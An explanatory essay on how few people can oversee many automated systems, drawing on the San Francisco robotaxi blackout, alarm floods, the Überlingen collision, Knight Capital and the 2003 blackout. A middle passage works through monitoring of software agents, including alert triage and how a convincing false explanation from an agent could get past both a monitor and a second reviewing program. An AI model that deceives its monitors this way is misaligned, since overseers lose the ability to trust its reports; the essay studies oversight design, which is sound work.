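On 30 January, Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The city answered two weeks later with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with its emergency, fire and police departments. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle report, adds the mayor's text messages. Together they give this sequence:

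| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark. By Waymo's account, its cars cope well for the next few hours |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| 16:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still carrying passengers |
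| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
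| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |
| 20:24 | The co-chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, was counting stops rather than cars when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other stops, about 64, someone had to fetch the car.

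Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary waits in heavy traffic, so it overstates the effect of the failed traffic lights. The city counted 42 separate incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but this is an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. CBS News attributes the stops to a loss of mobile phone coverage. Waymo did not give the CPUC that explanation, and a backlog of requests could only have built up if many cars could still send them.

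### What each side knew

Each car had data about the junction in front of it but did not have the information that power was out across the district, because Waymo only later built a way to mark a blacked-out area. Remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines received the cars' requests. Waymo did not tell the CPUC how much of the wider outage the assistants could see, or whether any of them could release several cars at once.

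Waymo's managers knew about the power cut because it had reached their own buildings, but they misjudged how long it would last. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director told the city's elected supervisors in March that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. The managers also had no automatic alert for a surge in requests, and they wanted passengers to reach their destinations before the ride service stopped.

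City staff knew which streets were blocked but struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in all, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city also sent robotaxi companies two electronic messages telling them to avoid the area of the 17:32 fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew heading there. Communication from Waymo to the city was just as poor. Waymo's co-chief executive wrote at 20:24 that her teams had cleared the reported cars before 19:00 and had said they would inform the mayor. She apologised for the "disconnect".

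Suspending the service at 17:55 did not clear the streets, because cars already out still had to park or return to their depots past the same dark traffic lights. Even a perfect alert at 17:00 would have left only 14 minutes before the ambulance set out. Waymo had a better opportunity at 15:00, when it was already recalling cars for its own reasons and dispatchers were starting to call. To use it, someone at Waymo had to connect those calls with the outage and ask what would happen after sunset if the power stayed off.

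There had also been a warning six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. SFCTA lists further changes that Waymo described to the supervisors in March, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it runs for each remote assistant, or when it would have more capacity.

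California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can order cars out of an area electronically. Digital Policy Alert gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency provisions. These provisions carry out a 2024 law, so the outage did not prompt them, but they address its most embarrassing failure. A company could still meet the 30-second limit without having anyone free to move the car.

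Companies must now also report "immobilizations". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV had learned of these only from social media and the news. The reports must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. A stop counts only if someone has to fetch the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, receives its confirmation and drives on would not count, and most of the failures on 20 December were of this kind. The CPUC's two-minute measure does cover such stops, but Waymo treats its regular reports of them as confidential. It released the December figures voluntarily, three weeks after refusing to do so at a hearing.

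No regulator appears to have published its own findings on the cause. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had asked Waymo about the outage, but its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, deals with permits, exemptions, service areas and airports. The city had asked for compulsory emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that traffic jams involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July led the mayor to ask the state for tougher standards. In August, Waymo announced that the CPUC had approved a large expansion. In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of its cars' behaviour near roadworks, not the outage.

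### Ten helpers and two hundred cars

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can look after. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it as

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can look after 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots. While the person attends to one robot, the other nine work, and the person returns to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

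This works only if the robots need help at different times. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) accounts for the time that drones spend waiting for their controller. In a simulation, this cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. The largest delays came from lost situation awareness, when a drone needed help and the controller had not noticed.

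Suppose a company has 200 cars and 10 remote helpers. Each car needs help about once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. Fan-out, the number of cars one helper can manage, is then 60 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 121, so two helpers could manage the fleet. Ten seems more than enough, since each would be busy for only ten minutes an hour.

Then the traffic lights fail and all 200 cars request help at once. Each helper has 20 requests, so the last car waits 20 × 30 seconds = 10 minutes for its answer. The average wait is just over 5 minutes. The number of helpers was chosen for requests that arrive independently, but here one event caused them all.

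The delays continue if each car reaches another dark traffic light five minutes after its release and sends another request. Ten helpers can answer 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 10 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands for the other five, which leaves about 100 cars stationary at any moment. Nineteen helpers could keep up with the repeated requests if they were evenly spaced. Answering the first burst within a minute would take 100 helpers, who would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

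Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 paper and later advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She told Axios that a power cut is "not an edge case" in California (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Backup staff would shorten the queue, but judging by the arithmetic, it seems a company also needs a way to reduce the number of requests its vehicles send.

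### One commander and a hundred robots

People can supervise far more robots if they give orders to groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) tested this in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, which studied an outdoor military research exercise at a US Army urban training site. One "swarm commander" used a virtual-reality display to direct a swarm of drones and ground vehicles. The commander assigned a task to a group, and software worked out how each robot should carry it out.

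The researchers estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and speech. Their algorithm combined cognitive, visual, auditory, physical and speech load. The commander also rated the workload. The estimates often rose above the overload threshold, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions.

The study shows that one trained person can direct about a hundred robots. It gives less evidence of how many people could do so, or for how long. An overseer also has to notice the one robot that is doing something dangerous, which is a different task from completing a mission.

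### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Chemical plants had to deal with too many simultaneous messages long before robotaxis did. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve that should have drained liquid from one vessel stuck shut, while the control system showed it as open. Staff tried to keep the unit running. The liquid eventually overflowed into the waste gas pipes, and one of them broke. About five hours after the storm, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people had minor injuries.

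Britain's Health and Safety Executive found in its 1997 report that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could not have read them all. Too many alarms had high priority, and no screen gave an overview of the process, which might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. The operators had hours to find the fault, but by the end they were busy dealing with its effects.

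The accident helped prompt EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems that a British engineering users' association first published in 1999. Under the guide, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, while more than a hundred is definitely excessive. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, has similar figures and defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. If a request for help counts as an alarm, the ten helpers with 20 requests each faced a flood.

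These limits come from control rooms, where operators know the plant and many alarms have a standard response. An alert about a software agent may require someone to read a long transcript, so a person might be able to handle fewer of them in the same time.

### Nine real alerts in a thousand

Floods also arise without any emergency when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

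10 × 0.90 = 9 real alerts

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

The company receives about 1,009 alerts a day, of which only nine (one in 112) are real. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is seven every ten minutes, so the company would need seven people on duty day and night to stay within EEMUA's comfortable rate. Approval fatigue would probably still make them miss some of the real alerts.

Catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine would add only one alert a day, so the workload depends much more on the false-alarm rate. To bring the total down to 144 alerts a day, or one every ten minutes, the monitor could flag only about 0.135% of harmless actions. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for judging severe alerts would be hard to meet if 1,009 of them arrived each day.

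Alerts about agents also arrive in bursts. Suppose 200 coding agents install software from the same internal store, and it fails at 10:00. Each agent asks permission to download what it needs from the public internet. Ten reviewers who take 30 seconds per request would face the same queue as the robotaxi helpers, and the last agent would wait until 10:10.

### Grouping, ranking and waiting safely

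The quickest way to shorten this queue is to group requests that have the same cause. If a manager takes three minutes to see that the software store is down, the reviewers will have answered 60 requests by then, and one reply can settle the other 140. Waymo's blackout marking does something similar. Grouping also shows people that 200 agents have lost the store, which is harder to see from 200 separate requests.

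Giving one answer to a group of requests is risky because the requests may differ in ways that matter. One of the 200 agents might request a malicious package whose name imitates a well-known one. Answering "yes" to the whole group would let it in, while "wait until the store is back" would be safe for all 200. In San Francisco, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the dark light as a four-way stop would have been wrong. Requests can also depend on one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology and society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff released them could matter.

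Ranking changes that order without changing the total work, so the car in front of a fire engine can get the next free helper instead of waiting ten minutes. A sensible ranking considers how soon harm will occur and whether anyone can undo it. An agent about to delete the only copy of a file should come before one that has saved a draft in the wrong folder, even if the monitor is less certain about the deletion.

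Ranking requests for help takes information that the machine sending a request may not have. On 20 December, the city knew where the fires were and Waymo knew where its cars were, so neither could have ranked the requests alone. Software traces also don't record by default whether an action can be undone. Ranking stops working when too much is urgent, as happened at Milford Haven. ISA-18.2 suggests giving the highest priority to only about 5% of alarms. If the queue never empties, low-ranked alerts go unread, including any that were ranked wrongly.

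A safe default reduces the harm done while a request waits. Waymo's cars stood still by default, which is usually safe for a single car, but a hundred cars stopped in junctions endanger people elsewhere in the city. Pulling over first would have been better where there was room. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues in the Chronicle's report that the cars would have avoided the traffic jams if they had been allowed to proceed without confirmation. He may be right about most junctions, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But an assistant had confirmed some of those crossings, so the total doesn't show how the cars would have done alone.

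A software agent's usual default is to pause. Pausing would have saved the records in the database example, because the agent did harm only by continuing. But an agent that pauses halfway through an update may lock other programs out of a shared file. Designers therefore have to choose a stopping point for each kind of task and test what happens when many agents stop together, including when the stops are automatic.

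In an automated first review, a second program checks the monitor's alerts before people see them. Suppose it passes on 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. Of the 1,009 alerts, about 8 real and 50 false ones would remain, so people would see about 58 a day, one in seven of them real. Two or three reviewers could give each alert proper attention during working hours.

In exchange, the company now misses about two harmful actions a day instead of one. To find the second program's mistakes, it could have people check a random 5% of the 951 alerts the program dismisses each day, or about 48. The dismissed alerts contain about 0.9 real cases a day, so the check would find one roughly every three weeks. The second program may also repeat the monitor's mistakes. If both rely on the agent's own explanation of what it did, a convincing false explanation could get past both.

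## The Überlingen collision: an automatic instruction the controller could not see

Designers sometimes let a machine issue orders directly when a person would have no time to review an alert. On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. On the night of 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS instructed the crew of a Russian passenger jet to climb just after an air traffic controller in Zurich had ordered them to descend. They descended and collided with a cargo plane, which was also descending because its own TCAS had instructed its crew to do so. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

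*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, times events to the second using flight recorders, radar data and the memory of one TCAS computer. The pilots were the operators of their own aircraft, and the controller was the overseer of both flights. He didn't know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do, because his screen didn't show it.

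### A climb for one aircraft, a descent for the other

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. From these replies it works out how far away each aircraft is, in what direction, and how fast the gap is closing. Every second it recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

When the instructions came, the aircraft over Überlingen were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left about 36 seconds before they collided.

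At high altitude, TCAS issues a "traffic advisory" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft's closest approach, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend", where possible without the aircraft crossing each other's altitude. The cargo plane, a Boeing 757, was about 50 feet lower than the passenger jet, a Tupolev Tu-154, so its crew received "descend".

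Pilots should respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If both crews do this for the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft moves up to 750 feet and they pass somewhat less than 1,500 feet apart, because they need time to reach that speed. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first instructions.

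The equipment could also transmit the advisories to control centres on the ground, but in 2002 nobody had activated that function.

### One controller and two workstations

The night shift in Zurich normally had two controllers and two assistants. When traffic thinned out, one controller would rest, an unofficial arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. At about 21:15 (all times are UTC), the second controller left for a lounge out of calling distance. This left the remaining controller responsible for the whole airspace and some of the supervisor's duties. The assistant who stayed in the room was not qualified to control traffic.

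Technicians were reorganising the centre's systems that night. They switched the radar to a fallback mode, which disabled the visual warning of approaching conflicts, and disconnected the main telephone system. The backup telephone system then developed a fault. The controller had agreed to both changes but did not fully know what the fallback mode would disable. Two extra technical staff on site could have helped him, but nobody had told him about their role.

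A delayed Airbus was also approaching the nearby airport of Friedrichshafen. To guide it, the controller had to roll his chair to a second workstation with its own screen and radio frequency. He also tried seven times to telephone the airport. The Boeing had reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50, and the Tupolev's crew reported the same altitude 21 seconds later. The two planes were still about 64 nautical miles apart, and he didn't notice that their paths would cross.

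BFU calculated that the controller had to order the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49 to keep the required distance between the aircraft. The visual warning should appear two minutes before aircraft come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The two aircraft came that close at about 21:34:59, so a working display would have shown the warning at about 21:33, some 50 seconds before his deadline. An audible warning still worked and sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

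Controllers at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe received their own warning at 21:33:24. From 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich and heard first a busy signal, then a ringing tone. They understood the danger but had no authority over the aircraft, and the rules required them to consult Zurich before acting outside their own area. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thinks this would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision. The BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency. Zurich's main telephone system was working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller, and three more calls from Karlsruhe went unanswered.

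Skyguide, the company that ran the centre, had written conditions for letting a controller work alone: the radar and communications had to be working properly, and the visual warning had to be available. These conditions appear in the report's appendices, which open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, objected in a dissent that BFU's conclusions could be read as blaming individuals. It argued that managers who knew about the technical work could at least have insisted on two controllers that night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

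### The last 50 seconds

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor was in command and handled the radio, while a pilot under his supervision flew the aircraft. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them.

| Time | Seconds left | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS announces traffic. They have been watching the Boeing on their display for over a minute | TCAS announces traffic. The copilot has just left his seat for the toilet | Has just been talking to the Airbus |
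| 21:34:49 | 43 | Hear the order, and the instructor passes it on before it ends | Can hear the order on the same frequency | Orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb". The pilot is already pushing the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend". The captain responds within about two seconds | Finishes his order |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | Descend | Has received no acknowledgement |
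| 21:35:03 | 29 | Acknowledge the repeated order and continue down | Descend | Repeats the order |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | Descend | TCAS: "increase descent". They descend faster | Is still dealing with the Tupolev |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | Look for the Boeing on the wrong side | Descend | Tells the Tupolev's crew that the traffic is on their right, at 36,000 feet. It is on their left and already lower |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | Descend | Report a "TCAS descent" | Is dealing with the Airbus and misses the report |
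| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot repeats "climb" | Descend | Is busy with the Airbus when his radar first clearly shows the Boeing's descent |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | Does not yet know |

The Tupolev's crew knew that the Boeing was at their altitude and probably expected to have to avoid it. The controller's order to descend came first and gave them a way to do so, and they had begun to descend when TCAS instructed them to climb. While they discussed the contradiction, nobody acknowledged the controller's order, so he repeated it more urgently. This ended the discussion and seemed to confirm that they should descend. He didn't know that they were silent because of an instruction from TCAS.

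Once the controller had the acknowledgement and saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved. He expected the Boeing to stay level. If it had, the Tupolev would have been 1,110 feet below it at the time of the collision, and the BFU agrees that his order would have prevented the accident if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS instructions would also have worked on their own. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and at 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 feet low, within normal tolerance.

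The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instructions promptly but needed 23 seconds to report them because the radio channel was busy. The BFU found that the crew had reacted correctly. Russia's dissent argues that they had heard the controller's orders to the Tupolev and had a real chance to avoid the collision. To do so, they would have had to realise within seconds that an order to another flight concerned the aircraft on their display, and then act against TCAS.

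Russia also argues that the Tupolev's crew could not climb, because they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller told them about traffic above. This may help explain why they kept descending towards the end. But they had received the automatic instruction to climb 17 seconds earlier, when they were still close to 36,000 feet.

### Giving TCAS priority

The BFU concluded that a crew must follow a resolution advisory without delay, even if it contradicts a controller's order. TCAS issues these advisories only when other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and asking the controller which instruction to follow could use up the time left for the manoeuvre. The crews also depend on each other, because each advisory is based on the other aircraft going the opposite way.

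In 2002 the rules conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described following controllers' orders correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, and the crew could not do both. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international flying rules, told pilots never to manoeuvre against an advisory, while another allowed them to use their own judgement. ICAO has since given the advisory priority over a controller's order.

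This rule can replace shared awareness when only seconds remain. If the Tupolev's crew had climbed at 21:34:56, the controller would still have been wrong about what both aircraft were doing, but the aircraft would have passed each other safely. The crews would not have needed to talk to each other either, because each could have relied on the other to follow TCAS.

Everyone has to know the rule well enough to follow it without discussion. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS and passed a test, but their company had no simulator equipped with it, and neither pilot had ever followed a real advisory. A written rule that advisories take priority over the controller might not have been enough for them while a controller was repeating the opposite order.

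Automation can remove this hesitation. In a 2011 trial in Toulouse, the autopilot carried out the manoeuvre itself. This cut the response delay to no more than four seconds, according to *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS.

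The rules for controllers depend more on communication. In 2002, ICAO already told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported an advisory. But the controller in Zurich missed the Boeing crew's report, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs.

### Showing the advisory to the controller

A "downlink" would send each advisory to the controller's screen automatically. EUROCONTROL studied the idea from 2003 to 2007. *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project* (2025), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, reports that the study found a downlink technically feasible and possibly beneficial, but that there was not enough data to determine how much it would improve safety.

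Early experiments with the downlink were encouraging. In one from November 2003, described in EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009), most of the 30 controllers from ten European centres saw clear benefits. That was only their opinion, but a later simulation also measured performance. Controllers in that simulation gave orders that contradicted an advisory only when they had no downlink. With one, they better remembered events caused by a pilot's or controller's error, and there was no sign that it distracted them from other aircraft. A similar simulation of traffic around airports was inconclusive, because advisories caused by such errors, which are harder to handle, occurred much more often in the runs with a downlink and biased the comparison against it.

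Delay could remove much of the benefit. Zurich's radar picture updated at about 21:35:00, four seconds after the advisories. If they had appeared with that update, the controller would have had three seconds to understand them before he repeated his order at 21:35:03. If transmission had taken more than four seconds, they would not have appeared until the next update, at 21:35:12. A display that didn't depend on the radar cycle would have given him up to seven seconds.

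The controller was also using two screens and two radio frequencies, and had already missed an audible warning and a radio report. Brooker's *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems* argues that the display should be as simple as possible, preferably on a type of screen controllers already use.

Deciding what the controller should do with the information is harder. A downlink shows what TCAS has instructed, while the radar shows, with a delay, what the aircraft is doing. In Zurich the screen would have shown "climb" beside the Tupolev as it descended. This would have been a very useful warning, but it could also have tempted the controller to intervene. Telling the Tupolev's crew to follow TCAS might have saved both aircraft. But TCAS can reverse its instructions during an encounter, and a controller who repeated an outdated "climb" would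 create the conflict that the downlink is meant to prevent. BFU doubted that he could have found a safe order in the time left even if he had noticed that both aircraft were descending. The safest use of a downlink is probably as a signal to stop giving those aircraft orders to turn, climb or descend.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller* reports later simulations, held at Langen, Germany, in 2014, that again found the downlink feasible but were inconclusive about the best procedure, the safety benefit and the display design. The simulations could not reproduce authentic advisories. Recording advisories on the ground for later analysis has fewer obstacles, since nobody has to act on them in seconds. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* describes a system for this as mature and proven in the field, but states that using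 it in live traffic control would require further validation and a safety and security assessment.

### When TCAS is wrong

The accident also tests the rule of priority, because one TCAS instruction made matters worse. TCAS had told the Boeing to descend when the Boeing was the lower aircraft. According to the altitudes stored in the Tupolev's computer, the Tupolev was lower by 21:35:10. The TCAS instruction "increase descent" therefore sent the Boeing down towards the Tupolev, and BFU confirms that the vertical gap shrank when the crew complied.

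The TCAS version on both aircraft could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way. To prevent frequent changes of direction, it did so only when the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending together with too little height between them for a reversal. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. EUROCONTROL calculated that it would have produced a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction.

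Letting the Boeing's crew overrule TCAS would probably not have helped. They could see the Tupolev's lights, but in the dark, with no visible horizon, they could not judge its altitude or path. In the BFU's view, pilots have no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. Requiring pilots to follow TCAS can therefore still be the best available rule when an instruction is wrong, if nobody can recognise the error in time. The remedy was better software that could detect when one crew was not following its instruction.

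False data is harder to deal with. Suppose two aircraft are safely 1,000 feet apart, but the upper one's altimeter reads 1,050 feet too low. Its transponder reports an altitude 50 feet below the other aircraft's, so its crew receives "descend" and the crew below receives "climb". If both comply at 25 feet per second, they will be at the same altitude 20 seconds later, about ten seconds before they pass each other. The controller can't correct the mistake, because his radar takes the altitude from the same transponder.

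In daylight, a pilot might see that the other aircraft is far above or below. German guidance in 2002 let pilots ignore the advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judged that no change of course was necessary, but they were never to manoeuvre against it. In this example, two crews who stayed level would pass safely. At night, they would have to rely on somebody finding the faulty altimeter before the aircraft met. Ground stations that measure aircraft heights can detect such a fault. Twenty-five minutes before the collision, one at Linz in Austria measured the Tupolev at 36,040 feet, so its altimeter was not the problem.

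## Knight Capital and the 2003 blackout: a fast failure and a slow one

Knight Capital and FirstEnergy both had more time to act than the crews over Überlingen, who had less than a minute. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had an hour and a half of warning on 1 August 2012. It then lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes while its staff looked for a fault in its trading software. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had nearly two hours between its alarm system failing on 14 August 2003 and the start of a blackout that reached New York and Ontario. In both cases, a stop that someone had authorised beforehand would probably have prevented most of the damage.

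### Seven servers with new code and one with old

The main account of Knight's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers. In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors that would open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the order marker that had once started Power Peg, so that it would now start the new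 code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that count earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg. An order for 1,000 shares, sent out 100 at a time, should produce ten child orders. Without the count, Power Peg would keep buying after the first 1,000 shares for as long as it ran.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. On the morning of 1 August, the marker therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

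### 97 emails before the market opened

Some customers had placed orders for trading before the main market opened at 9:30. SMARS processed these, and from about 8:01 another Knight system sent staff emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by 9:30.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording would have seemed strange to someone who knew that Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years and thought it had just deleted it, but other readers might have found the word "disabled" reassuring. Even after the market opened, nobody used the emails to diagnose the fault.

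Knight had 89 minutes to intervene before the market opened. A technician who read one of the emails at 8:05 would have had 85 minutes to find the server with the old code, or to keep SMARS switched off until somebody found it. The SEC concludes that either a procedure for monitoring these messages or a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

### 45 minutes of unwanted trades

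In all, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

Almost as soon as the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed large holdings building up in the "33 Account", where Knight's systems temporarily put trades that they could not match to a customer's order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the holdings came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, so viewers had to know it already. The screen also raised no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

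Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of short positions (sales of shares it did not own). If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, but had not connected the 33 Account to anything similar.

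Knight relied mainly on its technology staff, who tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. They probably suspected the new code because it was the latest change, and undoing the latest change is a common first step. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and further customer orders triggered it there too.

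Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million per minute of trading. At that rate, ten minutes of diagnosis cost about $100 million. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

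The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an engineer who wanted to disconnect SMARS would have had to justify shutting down one of the firm's main systems before anyone understood the fault.

Knight had also learned too little from an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks quoted prices using leftover test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems might send wrong orders for different reasons.

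### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes a similar gap in FirstEnergy's control room. Operators could not watch every reading from the grid, so they relied on software that sounded an alarm when something important changed. The last valid alarm on 14 August came at 14:14. The software then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The operators saw no new alarms, just as they would have if nothing were wrong on the grid. FirstEnergy's system had no function to warn them that the alarm software had failed.

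The rest of the system mostly kept working. It still collected accurate readings and sent them to neighbouring companies, and operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have gone through the readings by hand.

The computer staff received automatic pages about other failures. Several remote terminals began to stop working at 14:20. At 14:41 the main server for the alarm software failed, and a backup server took over its programs, including the stalled alarm software. The backup failed at 14:54. By 15:08 the staff had restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm software was still frozen.

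FirstEnergy's computer staff did not tell the operators that the servers were down, or ask them afterwards whether alarms were arriving again. The company says the staff learned of the alarm failure only at 15:42, when an operator told them. Until then, the operators, who were receiving no alarms, did not know about the servers.

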